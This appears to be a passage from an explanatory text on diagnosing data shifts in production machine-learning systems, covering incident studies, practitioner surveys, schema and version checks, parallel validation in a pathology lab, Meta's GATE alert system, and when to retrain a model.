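An organisation's complete incident records are less selective than news reports. In *How ML Breaks* (2020), Papasian and Underwood reviewed 96 outages of one large machine-learning pipeline at Google, using reports engineers wrote after each incident. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it came from running the system across many computers. Sixty of the outages were not directly related to machine learning. Many of these involved ordinary problems of large computer systems, such as software that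 ran tasks in the wrong order.

That split differs from the one between collection changes and real-world changes. Ordinary computing problems can include a failure to join training examples with the right data, which is also a collection change, and an overloaded server, which may only delay predictions without altering any data. The figure of 60 out of 96 therefore does not give the share of outages caused by data problems. It does suggest that a team investigating a failure should check the surrounding software before assuming that the world has changed.

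The tally covers a single pipeline at a company with unusually large systems, and a small lender or hospital may have a different mix of problems. Engineers can only report outages they notice, so these records would also miss a predictor that gets slightly worse each month while its software runs normally. Interviews with the engineers who maintain such systems may reveal some of these cases.

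## Studies of how engineers find the source, and the safeguards they use

Engineers who maintain predictors see many faults that are never reported to a regulator or in a newspaper. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly engineers and data scientists, from two banks, two online retailers, a financial technology company and an industrial company. Each group discussed how problems in real incidents were noticed, what people checked, and how they found the cause.

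### Tracing a fault across teams

Faults in the data, such as missing values or tables that had stopped updating, were the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. The participants mostly watched for faults inside their own systems, so this finding compares data faults with other internal faults, such as a server that stops responding. It does not show that collection changes are more common than real-world ones.

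The financial technology company was the only organisation whose monitoring Leest and colleagues rated as advanced, but one fault there still took "a pretty busy two weeks" to trace. Somebody had changed a configuration setting at the point where source data entered the system, and the effect passed through several stages of processing before it appeared as a rise in false positives. A participant in the same session said the company recorded configuration versions but did not automatically compare them with shifts in the data.

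Only two of the seven groups had a map, drawn by their software, of how data flowed from source tables to features. One used its map to quickly find which filter had shrunk its sample. But the maps did not alert engineers to problems, and the other group took a few months to notice that one of its filters was discarding a quarter of its data.

Split ownership makes the search harder because each team has only part of the evidence. Suppose one team at the streaming service builds the listening counts and another runs the model. When the join fails, the model team sees predicted departures more than double but can't see the join. The data team can see more zeros, but zero is a valid count, and the team doesn't know how the extra zeros affect the predictions. Participants in four sessions described this problem. They could not tell whether an alert came from a serious fault or a harmless change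 when they lacked upstream measurements, or whether a known fault mattered when they lacked downstream ones. Outside vendors make the search harder still, because customers usually can't read their code or logs.

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* and found a similar division of labour. Data engineers usually ran the pipelines, while the interviewees defined the features and decided how often to retrain. This stage depended on engineers taking turns on call and on teams inspecting data-quality alerts, although the researchers had expected it to need less human effort than building a model.

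The focus groups had some ways to tell the two sources apart. Four of them tracked customer segments separately. A national holiday affects one country, so a shift in every segment at once suggests an internal fault, and an outage in an upstream system did cause one such shift. This inference can be wrong, because a pandemic also affects every segment and a join can fail for one country alone. To learn about outside events, teams asked business analysts, who knew about marketing campaigns and supply problems, but the teams had no systematic record of such events to compare with their alerts.

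Two groups also made predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them. If the streaming service sent no discounts to a random sample of subscribers, it could measure how many leave when its predictions have no influence. Regulation or business risk prevented two other groups from doing this. None of the groups used causal graphs to attribute shifts, the method Budhathoki and colleagues propose.

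### A survey and a review

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took three days or more, and 12% said it took over a week. These figures cover every kind of problem, including slow responses and security breaches, so the time needed to trace a shift could be quite different.

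*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, company documents and other sources. The most common complaint, found in 31 of them, was that it is hard to isolate a root cause among connected components. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, in 30 sources, but only ten sources offered any way to address these problems. By contrast, 18 sources offered methods for measuring drift or distinguishing it from normal variation, while nine complained that this was difficult.

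Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production. Another 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45, mostly vendors' websites, had no formal evaluation. Claims that a product finds root causes are therefore often unsupported by published tests.

The survey gives less support to the idea that finding root causes is the main difficulty. When participants chose which improvements they wanted, explanations of problems and their causes received 7% of the choices, the fewest of eight options, while automatic setup received 19%. Two-thirds of the participants worked in teams of ten or fewer, and some of those teams may own their whole pipeline, which would make faults easier to trace. The review is not fully independent of the other studies, because all five of the survey's authors worked on it and its sources probably include the survey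 and the focus groups.

Self-report is good evidence of how people work, since a team knows whether it has a map of its data and who receives its alerts. It is much weaker evidence of how often each source of shift occurs, because people remember a two-week search better than a ten-minute fix, cannot report a fault that nobody noticed, and may be wrong about the cause of a failure. Leest and colleagues did not check the accounts against incident tickets or dashboards. In the survey, only 34% of participants, or about 31 people, answered the open question about the challenges of monitoring.

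### Schema and range checks

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned about unstable data dependencies, which are inputs whose behaviour can change over time, for instance because another team controls them. They also coined the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Shankar and colleagues give the example of replacing a feature's default value of 0 with −1, which can alter the behaviour of the entire system.

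In 2019, Breck and colleagues, also at Google, proposed checking each record against a schema, which lists each field's type and permitted range. For monthly listening time, the schema might require a number from 0 to 744, the hours in a 31-day month. It would reject a default value of −1 but accept the zeros from a failed join. Similarly, a schema for body weight in kilograms would accept 154 from a scale that had switched to pounds.

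The service would also need a limit on the share of unmatched records to catch the failed join, and it can calculate that share from the join indicator. One participant in the focus groups wanted such checks at every interface between stages, so that a fault would show up close to where it began.

Engineers can also check the model's predictions. One team in the focus groups expected about 5% of its cases to be positive and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with either the population or the model. This check detects the shift but does not identify its source.

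*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta already had schema checks, but they did not precisely catch the failures that harmed its models. Engineers also found it too hard to keep the checks up to date as the data changed and colleagues left.

### Version records joined to alerts

Software teams usually keep a history of their changes, so the missing piece is often the link to the data. A system that supplies it could work as follows:

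1. Every record carries the versions of the software, configuration and supplier's feed that produced it.
2. When an alert goes off, the system lists the versions that have changed upstream of the affected feature since the data last looked normal.
3. An engineer compares records from the old and new versions, preferably from the same day.

The second step requires a map of the data flow. If engineers made 40 changes in a week and the map shows that only three are upstream of the listening counts, they can rule out the other 37. The third step works best during a gradual release. If half the servers run the new software and only their records have shifted, a change in listening habits is unlikely to be the cause, provided that users are assigned to servers at random.

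Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, propose similar records for medical tests. Each laboratory result a model uses should come with its unit, measurement method, instrument platform, reagents and calibration status. Two laboratories can report the same substance in the same unit and still produce results that a model cannot use interchangeably.

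Li and Plebani distinguish two kinds of traceability. *Metrological traceability* connects a result to a reference standard through a documented chain of calibrations. *Algorithmic traceability* lets an auditor reconstruct how software turned source data into a prediction. A hospital needs both, since even a perfect software log will not show that a blood analyser was badly calibrated. They also recommend locking each released model and keeping a record of its data and software. The hospital should reassess the model's performance if someone retrains it, moves a threshold or alters an input mapping. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test whether these records shorten the search for a fault.

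### Advance notice from suppliers

Advance notice lets a team prepare for a change instead of relying on a version record afterward. An agreement with a data supplier could require the supplier to announce which fields will change and when, send sample records in the old and new formats, and keep the old feed running for a few weeks. When the mammography machines in Grampian received new software, advance notice would have given the researchers time to test the AI system's threshold before its recall rate jumped.

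There is little evidence that supplier agreements prevent failures. The review by Naveed and colleagues lists responsibility for schema failures across organisations as an open problem. The nearest working example is change control inside a hospital. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Geneva University Hospitals treats each change to stains, reagents, scanners or scanner software as a controlled event, and the laboratory must re-validate any algorithm that depends on the changed item. A hospital can impose this rule on its own laboratory more easily than a lender can impose it on a credit bureau.

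A supplier can also give notice only of changes it knows about. Equifax could not have warned lenders about a coding error it had not yet discovered. An agreement therefore needs a second clause requiring the supplier to report errors once it finds them, with the affected dates and fields, so that customers can identify the bad records.

### Running old and new methods in parallel

Running both methods on the same cases turns paired measurement, which isolates the effect of the method, into a routine procedure. The Geneva hospitals process more than 230,000 tissue slides a year, and their guide describes how to introduce an updated scanner or other equipment:

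1. Keep the validated system in use, and process a subset of slides on both systems.
2. Run the algorithm on both sets of images and compare its final outputs, such as whether each slide shows an infection.
3. If the outputs agree, move the new system into routine use step by step.
4. Continue to track the algorithm's scores and the mix of cases, in case the comparison missed something.

Janowczyk and colleagues recommend matching the amount of re-validation to the size of the change. They call for comprehensive re-validation for a new model of scanner. For a replacement or upgrade within the same model, they say it may be enough to scan a reference slide on both machines, measure the colour difference and confirm that the algorithm's outputs stay within preset limits.

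One of their own tools looks for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, on about 100 slides a week. Before release, the staff confirmed that it gave comparable results for the same slides on different scanners. They now check four representative slides per scanner model every quarter and after events such as a scanner software update. Four slides can reveal a gross failure but are likely to miss a smaller one. If an update changed the diagnosis on 10% of slides, the chance that four random slides would all look normal is 0.9⁴, or 66%, compared with 4% for 30 slides. Choosing difficult slides would make the check more likely to detect a change.

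Difficult slides also matter because a comparison of final diagnoses can miss a drop in scores if it leaves them out. Suppose the tool calls a slide positive above a score of 0.5, and a new scanner lowers the score of every infected slide by 0.2. Slides that scored 0.9 now score 0.7 and are still called positive, but a slide with a faint infection that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and is called negative. The hospital's automatic monitoring may still catch the change, because it tracks the distribution of scores as well as the share of positive slides.

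If the outputs disagree, Janowczyk and colleagues advise the laboratory to correct the staining, scanning or data handling before changing the algorithm. A locked algorithm does not change on its own, and altering it creates a new version that needs validating again. This advice suits a laboratory whose own process has caused the problem, but it would not help if the patients had changed, because the laboratory would have no fault in its process to correct.

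Parallel running also requires that the same thing can be measured twice. A laboratory can rescan a glass slide, and the streaming service can reprocess stored listening events, but nobody can retake the temperatures of last year's emergency patients under this year's rules. The guide draws on the hospital's experience and does not report how many faulty changes parallel running has stopped.

### More checks and more false alarms

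Running all these checks can give engineers too many alerts. Meta's pipelines can have 20,000 features or more. If each follows a normal distribution and an alarm sounds whenever one is more than three standard deviations from its average, chance alone will produce about 54 alarms a day. Meta tried a simpler rule, which notified an engineer when the share of filled-in values for a feature dropped by more than 30%, but it gave so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Survey participants and engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues also complained of alert fatigue.

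One team in the focus groups treats a shift as important only if several measurements change together, such as the share of blanks in a feature and the distribution of predictions. Suppose each of two checks gives a false alarm on 5% of days and catches 90% of faults, independently of the other. Either check alone would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring both to go off would reduce that to about one a year, but would also reduce the share of faults caught from 90% to 81%.

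The two checks are related, and comparing them can help a team decide what to fix first. A failed join in an important table changes the results of both, while blanks in a feature the model hardly uses change only the first, and the team can safely leave those until later. A fault that attaches test results to the wrong patients might change neither, since it adds no blanks and may leave the overall distribution of predictions almost unchanged.

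Shankar and colleagues' system at Meta, called GATE, combines thousands of signals. For each day's data, it works in four steps:

1. Summarise every feature with six statistics, such as the share of filled-in values, the average and the number of different values.
2. Express each statistic as its distance from the average of the previous seven days, measured in standard deviations.
3. Average these distances within groups of features that normally move together, so that one fault does not set off hundreds of separate alarms.
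4. Compare the result with the most similar earlier days, and raise an alert if even those are unusually different.

The last step accounts for regular patterns. A quiet Sunday looks unusual compared with the past week's average but normal compared with other Sundays.

The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month. They set each method's alert threshold to catch 90% of failures, then compared precision, the share of alerts that corresponded to a real failure. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, where failures were far more common. The 2.9 figure rests on few events, since under the strictest definition of failure the first dataset had only about five bad days.

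GATE can narrow the search for the source of a shift but does not identify it. The researchers counted a day as a failure if the model's errors rose, its probabilities became poorly calibrated or users' clicks fell sharply, and all three can happen because people have changed. In one incident, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in performance. Most of the model's 10,000 or more features had at least one odd statistic, but the most anomalous group contained many features related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

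### Delaying retraining until the source is known

Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule, and participants in the survey described automatic retraining as a common response to drift. A team can easily retrain a model on faulty data before anyone diagnoses the fault. Meta retrains some models every few hours, and fixing a bug there often takes longer. The usual test of a new model doesn't reveal the fault, because the held-out records come from the same faulty data and the model does well on them. When engineers repair the fault, performance drops again, as it did when the streaming service repaired the join.

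Even when the world has changed, retraining can be premature. A participant at the financial technology company described temporary events that affected the training data. The model adapted to them, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared.

The right time to retrain therefore depends on the source:

| Source of the shift | What to do with the affected records | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
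| Collection fault that engineers can repair | Recompute or exclude them | After the repair, if at all |
| Permanent change in collection | Keep them, and convert older records where possible | Once there are enough comparable records |
| Temporary real-world event | Mark the period | Usually not, unless the event lasts |
| Lasting change in the risk itself | Keep them | As soon as outcomes arrive |
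| Unknown | Set them aside | After a diagnosis or a fixed deadline |

The deadline is there because waiting can also do harm. Shankar and colleagues describe a trade-off at Meta, where blocking too many updates leaves an outdated model in use and blocking too few lets a corrupted one through. In Western Australia, retraining every six months made forecasts of hospital beds much more accurate, even though nobody had established why the inputs had shifted.

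If p is the chance that the latest data are corrupted, holding back the new model is worthwhile when

p × cost of using a corrupted model > (1 − p) × cost of keeping an outdated one

If a corrupted model does nine times as much damage as an outdated one, holding back an update is worthwhile whenever the probability p that the data are corrupted is above 10%. Up to nine in ten holds would then be unnecessary, and engineers would soon ignore alerts that were wrong that often. A team can therefore let a sensitive check hold back updates automatically and page engineers only when the evidence is stronger, as long as the hold ends by itself once the data look normal again.

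During a hold, the team can still train the new model and test it on reference data from before the shift. After the failed join, this test would give a clear warning, because the retrained model would predict far too few departures. But a correctly retrained model would also do poorly on the test if a rival's offer had made inactive subscribers more likely to leave, because it would predict too many departures on the old data. A poor result shows that the new model has learned something different from the old one, and the team still has to check the join to find out whether the difference comes from a data error.
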